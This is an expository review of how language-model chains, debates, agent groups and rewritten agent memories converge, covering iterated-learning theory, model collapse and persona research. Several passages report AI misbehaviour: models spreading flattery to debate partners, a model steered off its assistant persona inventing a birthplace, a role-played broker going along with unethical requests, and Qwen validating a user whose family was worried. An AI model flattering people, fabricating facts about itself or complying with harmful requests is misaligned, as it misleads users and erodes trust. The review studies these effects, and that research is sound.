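The score was above 1 for every model, which the researchers interpret as local separation. But it can't be below 1. The average on top always equals the one on the bottom plus the average squared distance from the other model's endpoints to A's centre. If two models had exactly the same endpoints, both would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than that:

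| Model | Separation score | Spread across topics, last turn ÷ first turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 |

For each of the last four models, Gemini Flash's endpoints were on average closer to that model's centre than the model's own endpoints were. The silhouette score is a better test. It runs from −1 to 1 and compares each endpoint's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. Grouping the endpoints by model gave a score of 0.066, which is above chance but weak. Grouping them by topic gave a negative score, but this means little because the researchers had already subtracted the topic averages.

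The last column of the table is a more direct test of whether these regions are attractors, because an attractor should bring different starting points together. Debates on different topics ended closer together than they began for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen, but further apart for the other five models. Those five seem to have a recognisable style that still lets their text vary a lot with the topic.

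### When the partners differ

Ko and Geiping then tested whether a different partner changes where a model ends up. They defined the contraction between two partners as

contraction = 1 − (distance between their endpoints in mixed-play) / (distance between their endpoints in self-play)

A value of 100% would mean that the partners' last replies had become identical, and 0% that they were as far apart as in self-play. The mean over 17 pairings was 23.6%. The gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano shrank by 68.0%, while Grok and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart than in self-play. These figures compare debates on the same topic. When the researchers averaged each model's endpoints over all topics before comparing them, the mean rose to 44.0%, because averaging hid many of the remaining differences.

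Partners can get closer because both move or because only one does. To distinguish these cases, the researchers drew a line from model A's self-play endpoint to model B's, and measured how far along it A ended up in mixed-play:

pull on A = (distance A moved along the line toward B) / (length of the line)

A pull of 0 means that A made no progress toward B's usual endpoint, and 1 means that it reached it. Claude Haiku was the hardest to move, with an average pull of 0.266 across its partners, and in four of its five pairings it clearly pulled its partner more than it was pulled. GPT-4.1 nano looks the easiest to move, with an average of 0.665, but it had only one partner, GPT-4o mini. Grok and Qwen appear twice among the 17 pairings, once in each order. Both times the pull on Grok was about 0.25 greater than the pull on Qwen, so this difference at least seems repeatable.

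The partners' endpoints lay off the line between their self-play endpoints by an average of 0.817 times its length, or about 8 units if the self-play endpoints are 10 units apart. Both would lie on the line if the partners simply averaged their styles, so most of the final position isn't a blend of the two.

Most of the sideways distance reflects how much a model's endpoints vary anyway, so it doesn't mean that the partners created a new style together. When the researchers replaced each mixed-play endpoint with one from the same model's self-play on another topic, the average sideways distance was still 0.752.

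The pull needs a similar baseline. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, three points chosen at random are usually about equally far apart, so they roughly form an equilateral triangle. The third point is then halfway along the line between the other two and 0.87 of that line's length to the side. So if repeated runs of a debate ended at widely scattered points, a model could show a pull of about 0.5 without being influenced by its partner. The averages across the seven models are about 0.48 along the line and 0.81 to the side, which is close to what such scatter would produce. The contraction and the differences between partners are better evidence of influence, because random scatter of equal size would produce neither.

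### Which manners spread

To find out what the positions meant in practice, Ko and Geiping had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, score each turn for traits such as agreement, flattery and comment on the conversation itself. They measured the spread of a trait by comparing each partner with its own self-play:

transfer from A to B = (B's average score when paired with A) − (B's average score in self-play)

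Claude Haiku's most distinctive habit was commenting on the conversation itself. In self-play, it scored 0.33 for this on a scale from 0 to 1, while Qwen scored about 0.12. When other models debated Claude Haiku, their scores rose by 0.15 on average. In a debate about banning mobile phones in schools, Claude asked whether the two had tested their consensus or were just reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as "a critical metacognitive insight" and began analysing the conversation too. In some pairings, partners also picked up Claude's use of bold type, its references to being an AI and its attempts to end the conversation.

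Flattery spread most from Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen and GPT-4o mini, which raised their partners' flattery scores by 0.08 to 0.12. A debate about school uniforms between GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite turned into an exchange of thanks and compliments that hardly mentioned uniforms. Partners can also become less agreeable. When models talked with Grok, their agreement with the previous turn was 0.28 lower than in self-play, on a scale from −1 to 1.

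Some of this may just be the partner responding to what Claude says. If one speaker remarks that the debate is going in circles, a relevant reply has to discuss the debate itself, whatever the other speaker's habits are. To find out whether the partner has adopted the habit, researchers could replace Claude with another model halfway through and see whether the partner keeps commenting on the debate.

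Debates also generally became friendlier as they went on. Between the first three turns and the last three, average agreement with the previous turn rose from 0.28 to 0.69, and the share of rebuttal fell from 16% to 6%. Because the transfer measure subtracts each partner's self-play score, this trend can't explain the differences between Claude, Gemini and Grok. But it means two models can sound as if they are reaching agreement just because the debate has gone on for a while.

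Self-play debates end much like open conversations, even when the models are assigned a topic. Claude Opus stopped arguing and wrote lines like "Stillness shared". GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite repeatedly expressed appreciation and agreement. Nemotron, a small model from Nvidia, turned its claims about evidence into slogans.

### Stance in the debates

Ko and Geiping measured stance separately. After every turn, they asked each debater, with the whole conversation in its prompt, to rate six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For free college, one statement was "Everyone deserves the opportunity to get a college education."

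When neither copy had an assigned side, the models settled at different levels of support for the proposals. Grok remained more supportive, and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint of 3. The models did not amplify their initial leanings to an extreme. These levels are averages over topics as different as the death penalty and the four-day week, so they don't amount to a political position. They could partly reflect how readily a model endorses any proposal.

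When models were assigned sides in mixed-play, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to soften their positions, whichever side they had. In some debates, GPT started as an opponent and became more supportive. Grok kept a strong stance throughout. Convergence toward the middle was therefore common, but neither it nor polarisation was a general rule.

Manner can also converge when stance does not. Grok's replies as a supporter and as an opponent ended up close together in the embedding space, but its ratings of the statements stayed far apart.

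### Agreement, accepted fact or a built-in leaning?

Studies of larger groups have tried to find out what opinions converge on, though the early ones used models that are now very old. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ten GPT-3.5 agents different personalities and opinions about a claim. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another read it and reported its own view, which a separate program converted to a score from −2 (strongly negative) to 2 (strongly positive).

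The researchers tested 15 topics with a known answer, wording each as both a true claim and a false one. Opinions began evenly spread, with a standard deviation of 1.49. They ended at an average of −1.33 (standard deviation 0.60) when the claim was false and 0.52 (standard deviation 0.66) when it was true. The groups moved toward accepted fact, but they rejected false claims more strongly than they endorsed true ones.

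This difference was especially large in a test on global warming. In one group, all ten agents began by strongly agreeing that global warming is a hoax and ended by rejecting that claim, at −1.3. In another group, all ten began by strongly rejecting the claim that global warming is real and moved only to −1.2, so they still rejected it. Both groups started out denying global warming, but they reached opposite conclusions because the claim was worded differently. Chuang and colleagues suspect that training taught the model to refute falsehoods more than to affirm truths.

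Much of the drift did not require discussion. In a control where the agents reported their opinions ten times without communicating, their answers still tended to move toward the accepted fact. The apparent persuasion may therefore be a model gradually ceasing to follow its assigned role.

When Chuang and colleagues instructed the agents to dismiss anything that contradicted their beliefs, the groups stayed divided, with standard deviations of 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones. The researchers also compared agents that kept a full log of their experiences with agents that kept rewriting a short summary. Rewriting did not make opinions more uniform in this experiment. Opinions ended up slightly more varied with the summary in all six conditions, but the differences were small relative to the uncertainty.

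Accepted fact can't explain convergence on questions of value. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 play Republicans and Democrats who debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent, told only "You are an American", served as a measure of the model's own leaning. Across 40 debates per topic, both partisans moved toward this agent's position, and they moved in the same direction when it was absent.

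Even two Republican agents became more moderate when they talked to each other. In a comparable experiment with people, discussion among supporters of the same British party increased polarisation. Groups of models can therefore be a poor guide to how people would behave.

Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed a Mistral model's leaning by having it answer 100 political questions as a Republican, 20 times each, and training it on the answers. The neutral agent's rating of racism as a problem fell from 8.4 out of 10 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how many weights the training could adjust. The partisan agents shifted too, although their role descriptions stayed the same. This is strong evidence that the model's leaning affects where a debate ends, but weaker evidence about the discussion itself, because the training also changed the agents' starting positions.

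A model might instead agree with whatever statement it is asked about. Researchers can test this by reversing the statement. A model drawn toward one opinion should then reverse its answer, while a model drawn toward agreement should say yes both times. Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, using the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. They ran groups of 140 agents whose initial opinions were spread evenly over seven levels of agreement.

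The groups came to agree with the statement whether it said the ship was the same or different, so they had converged on agreeing rather than on a view about the ship. With Mistral, the mechanism is fairly clear. Agents usually accepted arguments from others who agreed with the statement and moved one level toward them, but they seldom accepted arguments from those who disagreed. Each meeting was therefore more likely to increase an agent's agreement with the statement than to reduce it.

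The published version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025), concludes that the agents were selectively persuaded and did not conform blindly. That conclusion fits the Mistral agents better than the Llama agents, which accepted almost any opinion at high rates but still ended up agreeing with the statement.

Agreement and leaning can also operate together. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of agents typically converged on a shared opinion that varied by topic. It was often close to the opinion the model gave when asked without an assigned view. On some topics, though, the model DolphinMixtral ended up more positive than its unassigned opinion. Reversing the statement also failed to reverse its answers, so a fair test of a model's opinion needs both wordings.

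### Averaging does not explain the consensus

The DeGroot model, a classic model of opinion in groups, offers a useful comparison. Each person's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

x(t+1) = W x(t)

Here x lists the opinions and W contains the weights, with each person's weights adding up to 1. Two people who start at 0 and 10 and weight each other equally settle at 5. Whatever the weights, they can never settle at 12, because an average can't fall outside the range of the starting opinions.

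Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found that language models match this account in how fast they converge but not in where they end up. Disagreement shrank exponentially, at a rate closely related to the one predicted from the network of connections. But the final opinion depended strongly on the subject and the model's biases, and was largely independent of the starting opinions. That independence corresponds to a strength close to 1 on the scale that Perez and colleagues used for rewriting chains. The researchers scored opinions by sentiment, so a shared shift toward a more positive tone could look like a shift in opinion.

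*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) proposes fixing the classic account by giving every agent a hidden belief that pulls on its stated opinion throughout the discussion. Groups then settled within the range of these hidden beliefs. This is compatible with the earlier debates, in which the partisans' assigned opinions gave way to the model's own.

The network can prevent consensus as well as slow it down. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) used the Ship of Theseus again and varied how strongly agents were connected to others who shared their opinion. Groups converged more easily when they had many connections between agents who disagreed, while separate opinions could survive where agents mostly met others who agreed with them. The two models they tested also behaved differently in similar networks.

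The format of the answer may also affect how much agents converge. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents deciding how to allocate money tended toward consensus, but kept more variety when they could form opinions freely than when they had to choose from a list.

### Groups that disagree or become unpredictable

Some groups do not converge at all. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) simulated the jury from a well-known film and concluded that the agents "lack persuadability". It suggests that safety training may also make assistants reluctant to change position. The Llama groups, by contrast, agreed readily, so it is too simple to say that models are sycophantic. The paper recommends checking whether a panel's final votes just repeat its first votes.

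Testing one model alone may not reveal how a group of its copies will behave. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) found that interaction can magnify a model's bias, create a new one or overturn the original preference, and that the effect doesn't grow steadily with the number of agents. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that a shared bias appears once the agents' tendency to conform is strong enough relative to their initial bias and the randomness of the debate.

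A group of agents may also reach a different decision after a trivial change to the question. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five agents discuss 12 policy scenarios, each with three options, for 20 rounds. They removed all randomness, so repeating a run gave the same result. They then tried 20 versions of each scenario that differed only in phrasing or formatting. The discussions diverged over the rounds, and in several scenarios the final recommendation often changed.

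They measured divergence by fitting a straight line to log D(t) from round 3 to round 20, where D(t) is the average distance between the committees' preferences after round t. A positive slope λ means that differences grow roughly exponentially. They also measured divergence for committees run through commercial services, where identical runs can differ even at temperature 0. In one scenario, λ was 0.022 for five copies of one model without special roles and 0.095 for a mixture of models without roles. Over those 17 rounds, the first rate multiplies a difference by about 1.5 and the second by about 5.

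This result need not conflict with the finding that starting opinions hardly matter, because Yazici and colleagues changed what the agents believed at the start, while Shimao and colleagues changed the wording of the question. If the question stays in the prompt every round, a slight rewording affects every step, not only the first. Rewording can also flip a choice among three options when preferences are nearly tied. Each committee may still reach internal agreement, even if two committees settle on different options.

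Discussion caused part of the instability. Rewording a scenario often changed the decision less when the agents judged it once and independently than when they discussed it. Memory also contributed. When Shimao and colleagues cut the earlier arguments the agents could see from 15 to 3, λ fell in all four scenarios they tested.

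## Why do chains converge?

There are four main explanations. Each step may add a little of the model's own expectations to the text. A model's own kind of text may become easier and easier for it to predict. Training may have given the model a default character that it returns to. Or the chain may receive nothing new from outside. All four can be true of the same chain, but they imply different endpoints and different ways to stop the convergence.

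### Iterated learning

Linguists developed the theory of iterated learning to explain why human languages share so much structure. People learn a language from others who learned it the same way, so learners' biases affect the language again in every generation. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out the long-run effect of these biases if learners follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs from evidence.

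In their model, a learner sees data d from the previous learner, forms a belief h about what produced them, and then produces new data for the next learner. Before seeing any data, every learner gives each belief the same probability P(h), called the prior. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior, the probability of the belief given the data:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here P(d | h) is the chance that someone with belief h produces d, and P(d) is the average of that chance over all beliefs, weighted by the prior. The learner then draws one belief at random from the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the stationary distribution of such a chain is the prior. However the chain starts, the chance that a learner holds a given belief approaches that belief's prior probability as the chain gets longer.

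Suppose there are two beliefs, A with a prior of 0.8 and B with a prior of 0.2. People who believe A produce the datum "a" 90% of the time and "b" otherwise, and people who believe B do the reverse. A learner who sees "a" believes A with probability

0.9 × 0.8 / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.973

and a learner who sees "b" believes A with probability

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.308

If the previous learner believed A, the chance that the next one does too is 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308 = 0.906. If the previous learner believed B, the chance that the next one believes A is 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 = 0.374. In the long run, the share x of learners who believe A has to satisfy

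x = 0.906x + 0.374(1 − x)

which gives x = 0.8, the prior. The general proof is nearly as short. If beliefs already follow the prior, the data follow P(d), and the next learner holds h with probability Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h), where the sums run over all possible data. Intuitively, the first datum is only one piece of evidence, while the prior affects every step.

In this example, each step multiplies the influence of the starting belief by 0.906 − 0.374 = 0.532. This factor plays the same role as the slope s in the telephone-game study. After ten steps, chains that started from A and from B differ by 0.002 in their chance of holding A. If people produced their typical datum 99% of the time, each step would multiply the influence by 0.94, and the difference after ten steps would still be 0.54. Clearer data slow the convergence but don't change the long-run share, which is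 0.8 in both cases.

In a chain of texts, a restrictive instruction such as "rephrase" acts like clear data, because it preserves more of the previous text than "continue" does. The theory therefore predicts the weaker attractors that Perez and colleagues found under "rephrase". It also predicts that noise speeds up convergence, which would fit the stronger pull at higher temperatures. But it doesn't predict that the attractor's position should change with the instruction, and the attractor for positivity was higher under the open instructions. Each instruction could have its own prior, but then the theory predicts little unless someone can measure that prior separately.

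Griffiths and Kalish showed that the data end up distributed as if each learner had drawn a belief from the prior and produced data from it, without seeing any input. So the end of a long chain should resemble what the model writes when given the same instruction with no text or a very vague text. Comparing the two would test this directly.

The theorem also requires that a chain can get from any belief to any other and doesn't cycle with a fixed period. Paraphrasing may break both conditions. It preserves meaning, so a chain can't move between texts with different meanings, and the theory can at most describe the choice among wordings with the same meaning. A chain that strictly alternates between two wordings, such as "begin" and "start", breaks the second condition.

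All the learners must also share one prior. According to work reviewed in *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, when learners with different biases alternate, the chain tends to reflect the stronger biases. This could be why Claude Haiku pulled most of its debate partners further than they pulled it, though nobody measured how strong each model's biases were.

### When chains exaggerate a bias

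The result changes if learners always choose the most probable belief instead of drawing one at random. In the example above, they would choose A after "a" and B after "b", because the probability of A after "b" is only 0.308. The prior would then have no effect, and the long-run share of A would be 0.5. But if people produced the wrong datum 30% of the time, A would have a probability of 0.63 even after "b". Every learner would choose A, and its share would be 1.

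Exaggeration can also occur with little noise if some of the data fit both beliefs equally well. Suppose half the data do, and the other half are wrong 10% of the time. Learners choose A whenever the data fit both beliefs, and by Griffiths and Kalish's formula A's long-run share is 0.92. The share would be the same if the prior for A were only 0.6.

Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths applied this to language in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (2007) and concluded that transmission can turn weak biases into strong universals. An earlier conference version by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, with the same title, includes a small example. Each language expresses four meanings, using one of four types of form for each, and is fully regular if all the meanings use the same type. The learners' prior gave each of the four fully regular languages a probability of about 0.6%, slightly more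 than any irregular one. The long-run share of each regular language was 14.5% when each learner saw ten examples and 21% when each saw only three. With three examples, the four languages together rose from 2.3% in the prior to 84%.

*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* describes the same model and adds that the strength of the bias made no difference to the result, as long as there was one. The result depended on how little data each learner received. So if a chain of texts ends up extremely polite, the language model that wrote it may have only a weak bias towards politeness.

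This also qualifies the popular idea, proposed in the blog essay on Claude's "spiritual bliss", that repetition amplifies small biases. When learners sample, repetition reproduces the bias at its original strength. Amplification requires something that favours the most likely option at each step. Greedy decoding does this most clearly, and a temperature below 1 does it to a lesser degree. But drawing words at random doesn't guarantee that beliefs are drawn at random too, because a model at temperature 1 might reach the same judgement every time and vary only its wording.

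### Can a chain reveal a model's prior?

If chains converge to the prior, researchers can find the prior by running a chain. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried this with GPT-4. They told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and they gave the model that age in the next step. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each question, at temperature 1.

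The lifespan chains settled after about two steps, and chains about the causes of gene expression after seven or eight. The results mostly looked like those of earlier experiments with people, though Zhu and Griffiths had to compare them by eye. GPT-4 did better than people on the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate. The researchers also asked about events whose dates nobody can look up, and got median dates of 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

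To check the method, they used the estimated prior to predict GPT-4's new judgements about causes. The predictions correlated with the judgements at 0.86 for causes that produce an effect and 0.79 for causes that prevent one. A prior that treated every causal strength as equally likely gave 0.85 and 0.72. The estimated prior did a little better on this measure, but GPT-4's judgements apparently didn't depend much on the prior.

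Cui and Yu (2025) showed in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that a chain can settle into a pattern that isn't a prior. In one of Zhu and Griffiths' experiments, GPT-4 received the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in the next 100. The program then used that prediction to generate ten new flips. Most chains ended near all heads or all tails, which looks like a prior that coins are completely biased.

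Cui and Yu point out that copying the observed share would have the same effect. A model that copies the share predicts 70 heads in 100 flips after seeing seven in ten. The next ten flips might include eight heads by chance, so the prediction becomes 80. The share drifts until all ten flips are heads or all ten are tails, and then it can't change. A chain that starts with seven heads has a 70% chance of ending at all heads.

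The remedy is to start chains from different places, as in any test for an attractor. GPT-4o-mini failed this test, and its results closely matched the copying rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku passed, with predictions centred on a fair coin. On the lifespan question, every model Cui and Yu tried converged to a similar distribution from every start. They didn't test the original GPT-4, so we don't know whether its result reflects a prior.

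A chain may converge to the same distribution from any start and still not reveal the model's prior. In the question about superhuman AI, the program picked a year for human-level AI between 2024 and the last prediction, and GPT-4 then predicted when superhuman AI would follow. If a model always answered "ten years later", the average prediction would settle at 2044 from any start. Raising the program's lower limit to 2034 would move that average to 2054, although a real prior about the date shouldn't depend on the limit.

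Another objection is that a model has no single prior, because what it expects depends on the prompt. The coin experiment's instructions, for example, said the task was to "evaluate the bias in a coin", which could make a biased coin seem more likely. Zhu and Griffiths repeated their experiment about causes with four other cover stories, including one about detecting a special material in pencils, and the results again resembled those of people. This partly answers the objection, but it doesn't show what happens when the same question is worded differently. A chain measures what a model expects under a particular instruction, just as F includes both the model and the instruction.

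Their chains also differ from rewriting chains because a program generates the data at every step, using a fixed formula that the researchers chose to suit the question. When a model rewrites its own text, it both reads the current version and generates the next one, and nobody has written down the formula it follows. Iterated learning is therefore better supported as a general account of how bias accumulates than as a way to calculate where a particular text will end up.

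### Self-reinforcement

Wang and colleagues explain their paraphrase cycles by self-reinforcement, meaning that models keep favouring certain forms of text and so produce more of them. The evidence comes from perplexity. If the model gives the N words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each based on what came before, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. In the paraphrase chains, perplexity and the variety among candidate paraphrases both fell step by step. The researchers also measured how easily a model could get from each paraphrase back to the previous one. Going back was hard at first but eventually became about as easy as going forward, as a two-step cycle requires.

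Perplexity also fell when Wang and colleagues used one Llama model to score paraphrases by other models, which supports their suggestion that models share a preference for certain wordings.

In a rewriting chain, the text moves toward wording that the model tended to produce from the beginning. Calling this "self-reinforcement" is slightly misleading, because the model is frozen and doesn't receive the earlier versions, so its tendencies can't grow stronger. In a conversation, however, the earlier replies stay in the transcript, and each repetition can make the next one more likely. Such reinforcement may be how one conversation between copies of Claude Opus 4 accumulated 2,725 spiral emoji.

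Perplexity fell partly because the researchers continued each chain from the most probable of ten candidates. It probably also fell because the chains started with human writing, which tends to have higher perplexity than the model's own writing. Iterated learning with random sampling also predicts a fall, but only to the level of the model's ordinary output. Researchers could remove both causes by starting chains from texts that the model wrote from scratch and passing on one random paraphrase at each step. If perplexity still fell well below its starting level, the chain would be moving toward unusually predictable text, and not just toward the model's normal style.

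### The default character

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may determine many of these preferences. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for the assistant character inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. All three are much less capable than the strongest models.

They asked each model to play 275 characters, such as a debugger, a jester and a ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions as each. While the models wrote, the researchers recorded their activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. They then averaged these for each character. The main difference among the characters ran from bards and ghosts at one end to consultants and reviewers at the other, in all three models. The models' default behaviour was almost at the consultant end. Lu and colleagues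 defined the Assistant Axis as

axis = average activations as the default assistant − average activations in other roles

Changing the activations along this axis changed the models' behaviour. When the researchers pushed Qwen away from the assistant end, gave it the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With a stronger push, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, poetic prose.

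Some of the assistant character seems to predate post-training. When Lu and colleagues pushed base models toward the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose. This agrees with the telephone-game study, where tuning hardly moved the attractors for toxicity and positivity. But the OLMo checkpoints show that the way conversations end can still change several times during post-training.

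If the default character is an attractor, a model should return to it when there is no human to respond to. Ko and Geiping cite a similar argument, that without a human partner a model's character settles where training reinforced it most. GPT-5.2's procedures and OLMo's repeated offers of help fit this well, but Claude Opus 4's Sanskrit and silence do not, unless training reinforced them in some way nobody has identified.

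Conversations can also move a model away from its default. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. In one of these discussions, Qwen called a user whose family was worried about them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

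Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends mainly on the latest user message, not on where the model was before. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it moved from the previous reply.

In self-play, each copy of the model responds to the other's latest message. If one copy writes about whether it is conscious, the other is likely to give a less assistant-like answer, and the first then responds to that answer. Claude Opus 4's conversations moved from philosophy to spiritual language, and their endings resemble what the strongest push produced in Llama and Gemma. This account is plausible, but Lu and colleagues did not measure Claude or self-play.

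Their method for keeping a model in character, activation capping, could test whether movement along the axis leads chains to spiritual language. It raises activations along the axis to a minimum value whenever they fall below it. It reduced harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. If capped copies no longer ended up in spiritual language, movement along the axis would be a likely cause, but if they still did, the resemblance would be superficial.

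Lu and colleagues also describe a model returning to its default, which they see as a sign of an "Assistant attractor". A prompt told Qwen to play a broker of illegal financial information, and it went along with several unethical requests. After several ordinary how-to questions, it was back in its normal range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs. But how-to questions keep a model near the assistant end, so the user's questions may have brought it back. Messages that favour neither end would better test whether a model returns by itself.

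### Nothing new comes in

Because each text in a rewriting chain depends only on the one before it, information about the original can never increase. Information theory expresses this as

I(text(0); text(t+1)) ≤ I(text(0); text(t))

where I measures how much one text reveals about another. This is true of every frozen model and every instruction. It limits what a chain can remember, but it doesn't by itself predict an attractor. For chains to converge, the model also needs a bias that fills the gaps in a similar way each time.

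This explanation predicts that new material will delay or prevent convergence. The test in which a user sent Claude Mythos Preview nothing but "hi" fits this prediction. The test also suggests that losing the start of the text doesn't fully explain why chains converge, since a conversation keeps its opening in the transcript.

### What retraining adds

Retraining chains lose outside input too, but they also lose rare content by chance. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, studied this mathematically, using simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. If a word has frequency p and one generation's text is M words long, the chance that the word doesn't appear in it at all is

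(1 − p)^M

A word that makes up one in 100,000 words has a 37% chance of being absent from a text of 100,000 words. If the next model learns only from that text and gives unseen words no probability, the word cannot return. This can happen even without a bias against the word, when its expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next. Biologists call this process genetic drift, and GPT-4o-mini's coin chains follow nearly the same equation. Because the words that survive depend on chance, two retraining chains can both become less varied and still end up with different vocabularies.

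Riis also analyses what happens when people or programs choose which texts to publish. If they publish whatever the models typically produce, the text loses any structure that extends beyond the few words that fit in a model's context. If they favour quality, correctness or novelty, some of that structure can survive indefinitely.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) combines theory with an experiment on 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models. Each of ten generations started from the same original model and trained on 50,000 passages from the previous generation, so every learner had the same prior, as in Griffiths and Kalish's theory.

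The researchers measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical structures. A general loss of quality would lower this score steadily. Iterated learning theory predicts that the score will first rise, because learners favour regular patterns, and then fall, because nothing rewards informative text. In the experiment, the score peaked at 0.47 in the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When the researchers started with artificially regular text, the score rose only from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33, which is weaker evidence for the predicted rise. Testing whether a reader could use each passage's content and keeping the best 70% sustained the score, but keeping a random 70% did not.

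Some of these conclusions should also hold for a frozen model. Its biases act at every step, a narrow channel gives them more influence, and a filter that rejects bad versions can change where the chain ends. But a frozen model doesn't permanently lose vocabulary. Zhu and Griffiths note that their chains avoid model collapse because no training takes place. A frozen model can still use a rare word after 100 steps without it, if the sampling allows. It can't recover the name of a councilman who appeared only in the original article once the chain has dropped it.

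## How far is a rewritten memory like a chain?

Unlike a rewriting chain, an agent that rewrites its memory can recover a lost name if a user mentions it again. The two processes otherwise look alike, and the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) predicts that they will end alike. It warns that after enough rounds of summarising, an agent remembers a "sanitized, generic version of history". Its example is a hypothetical agent whose 350 exchanges in a week are summarised at least three times. Whether real memories behave this way depends first on how the agent stores them.

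### Logs, notes and summaries

Agent memory has three basic designs, which many systems mix. An append-only log keeps an unedited record of every session, and a search program fetches entries when the agent needs them. A notebook holds short notes that the model can add, change or delete individually. Some agents read the whole notebook each time, while others retrieve only the notes that seem relevant. A rewritten summary is a single text that the model replaces with a new version after every session.

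*Your Agents Are Aging Too* describes all these designs with one formula:

memory(t+1) = U(memory(t), session(t))

Here U is the procedure for updating the memory, including the model and its prompt, and session(t) is the latest conversation. If the session contains nothing new and U passes the whole memory through the model, this is the formula for a chain.

In a log, U only adds the new session at the end. The model never rewrites earlier entries, so their wording can't drift. The agent's answers can still get worse, because a longer log gives the search more chances to fetch the wrong entries. In one test, a user's budget app worked with ZephyrBank, and another person's app worked with StarlingBank. The search found both banks but missed the entries showing that StarlingBank went with the other person's app, and the agent named the wrong bank. The error didn't involve an attractor, because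 the existing entries hadn't changed.

In a notebook, each note is a separate chain with its own number of steps. A note that the model leaves alone for 40 sessions goes through no steps in that time. But some systems revise related notes whenever a new one is added, which makes them more like a chain. Errors can also happen in a single step instead of building up gradually. In one run, GPT-4o-mini recorded a user's favourite skincare brand as a "store" when it first wrote the note, and the note was still there at session 20. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes, including that one, and left five.

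The rewritten summary is the only design in which the model rewrites all the stored text every session, so it is the only full transmission chain. A common variant keeps the latest session word for word and merges older ones into the summary. Each session's text then enters the chain one step later, but the model still rewrites it at every step after that.

Rewriting can also make a memory more useful, because it brings together material from different sessions. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent scored 71% on questions that required information from several sessions when it rewrote its memory, and 0% when it did not. In familiar kinds of task, it acted on 64% of the facts it had about a user, compared with 8% without rewriting. These are averages over only three histories, but the differences are large.

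### What a chain leaves out

New evidence can correct a stored mistake. *Use and Disuse* (2026) followed an agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent failed to find an apple and a potato before it ran out of moves. After finding such objects in later episodes, it rewrote its memory to attribute the earlier failures to the number of moves that searching takes. In the same run, a tip about using a desk lamp gained support from several episodes and survived. The place where the agent had put a remote control came up only once and disappeared from the narrative.

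So evidence protects facts that keep coming up. A fact the user states only once has no such protection, and in a rewritten summary it is as vulnerable as a detail in a chain. New evidence may also fail to reach the agent. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because the search favours the summary.

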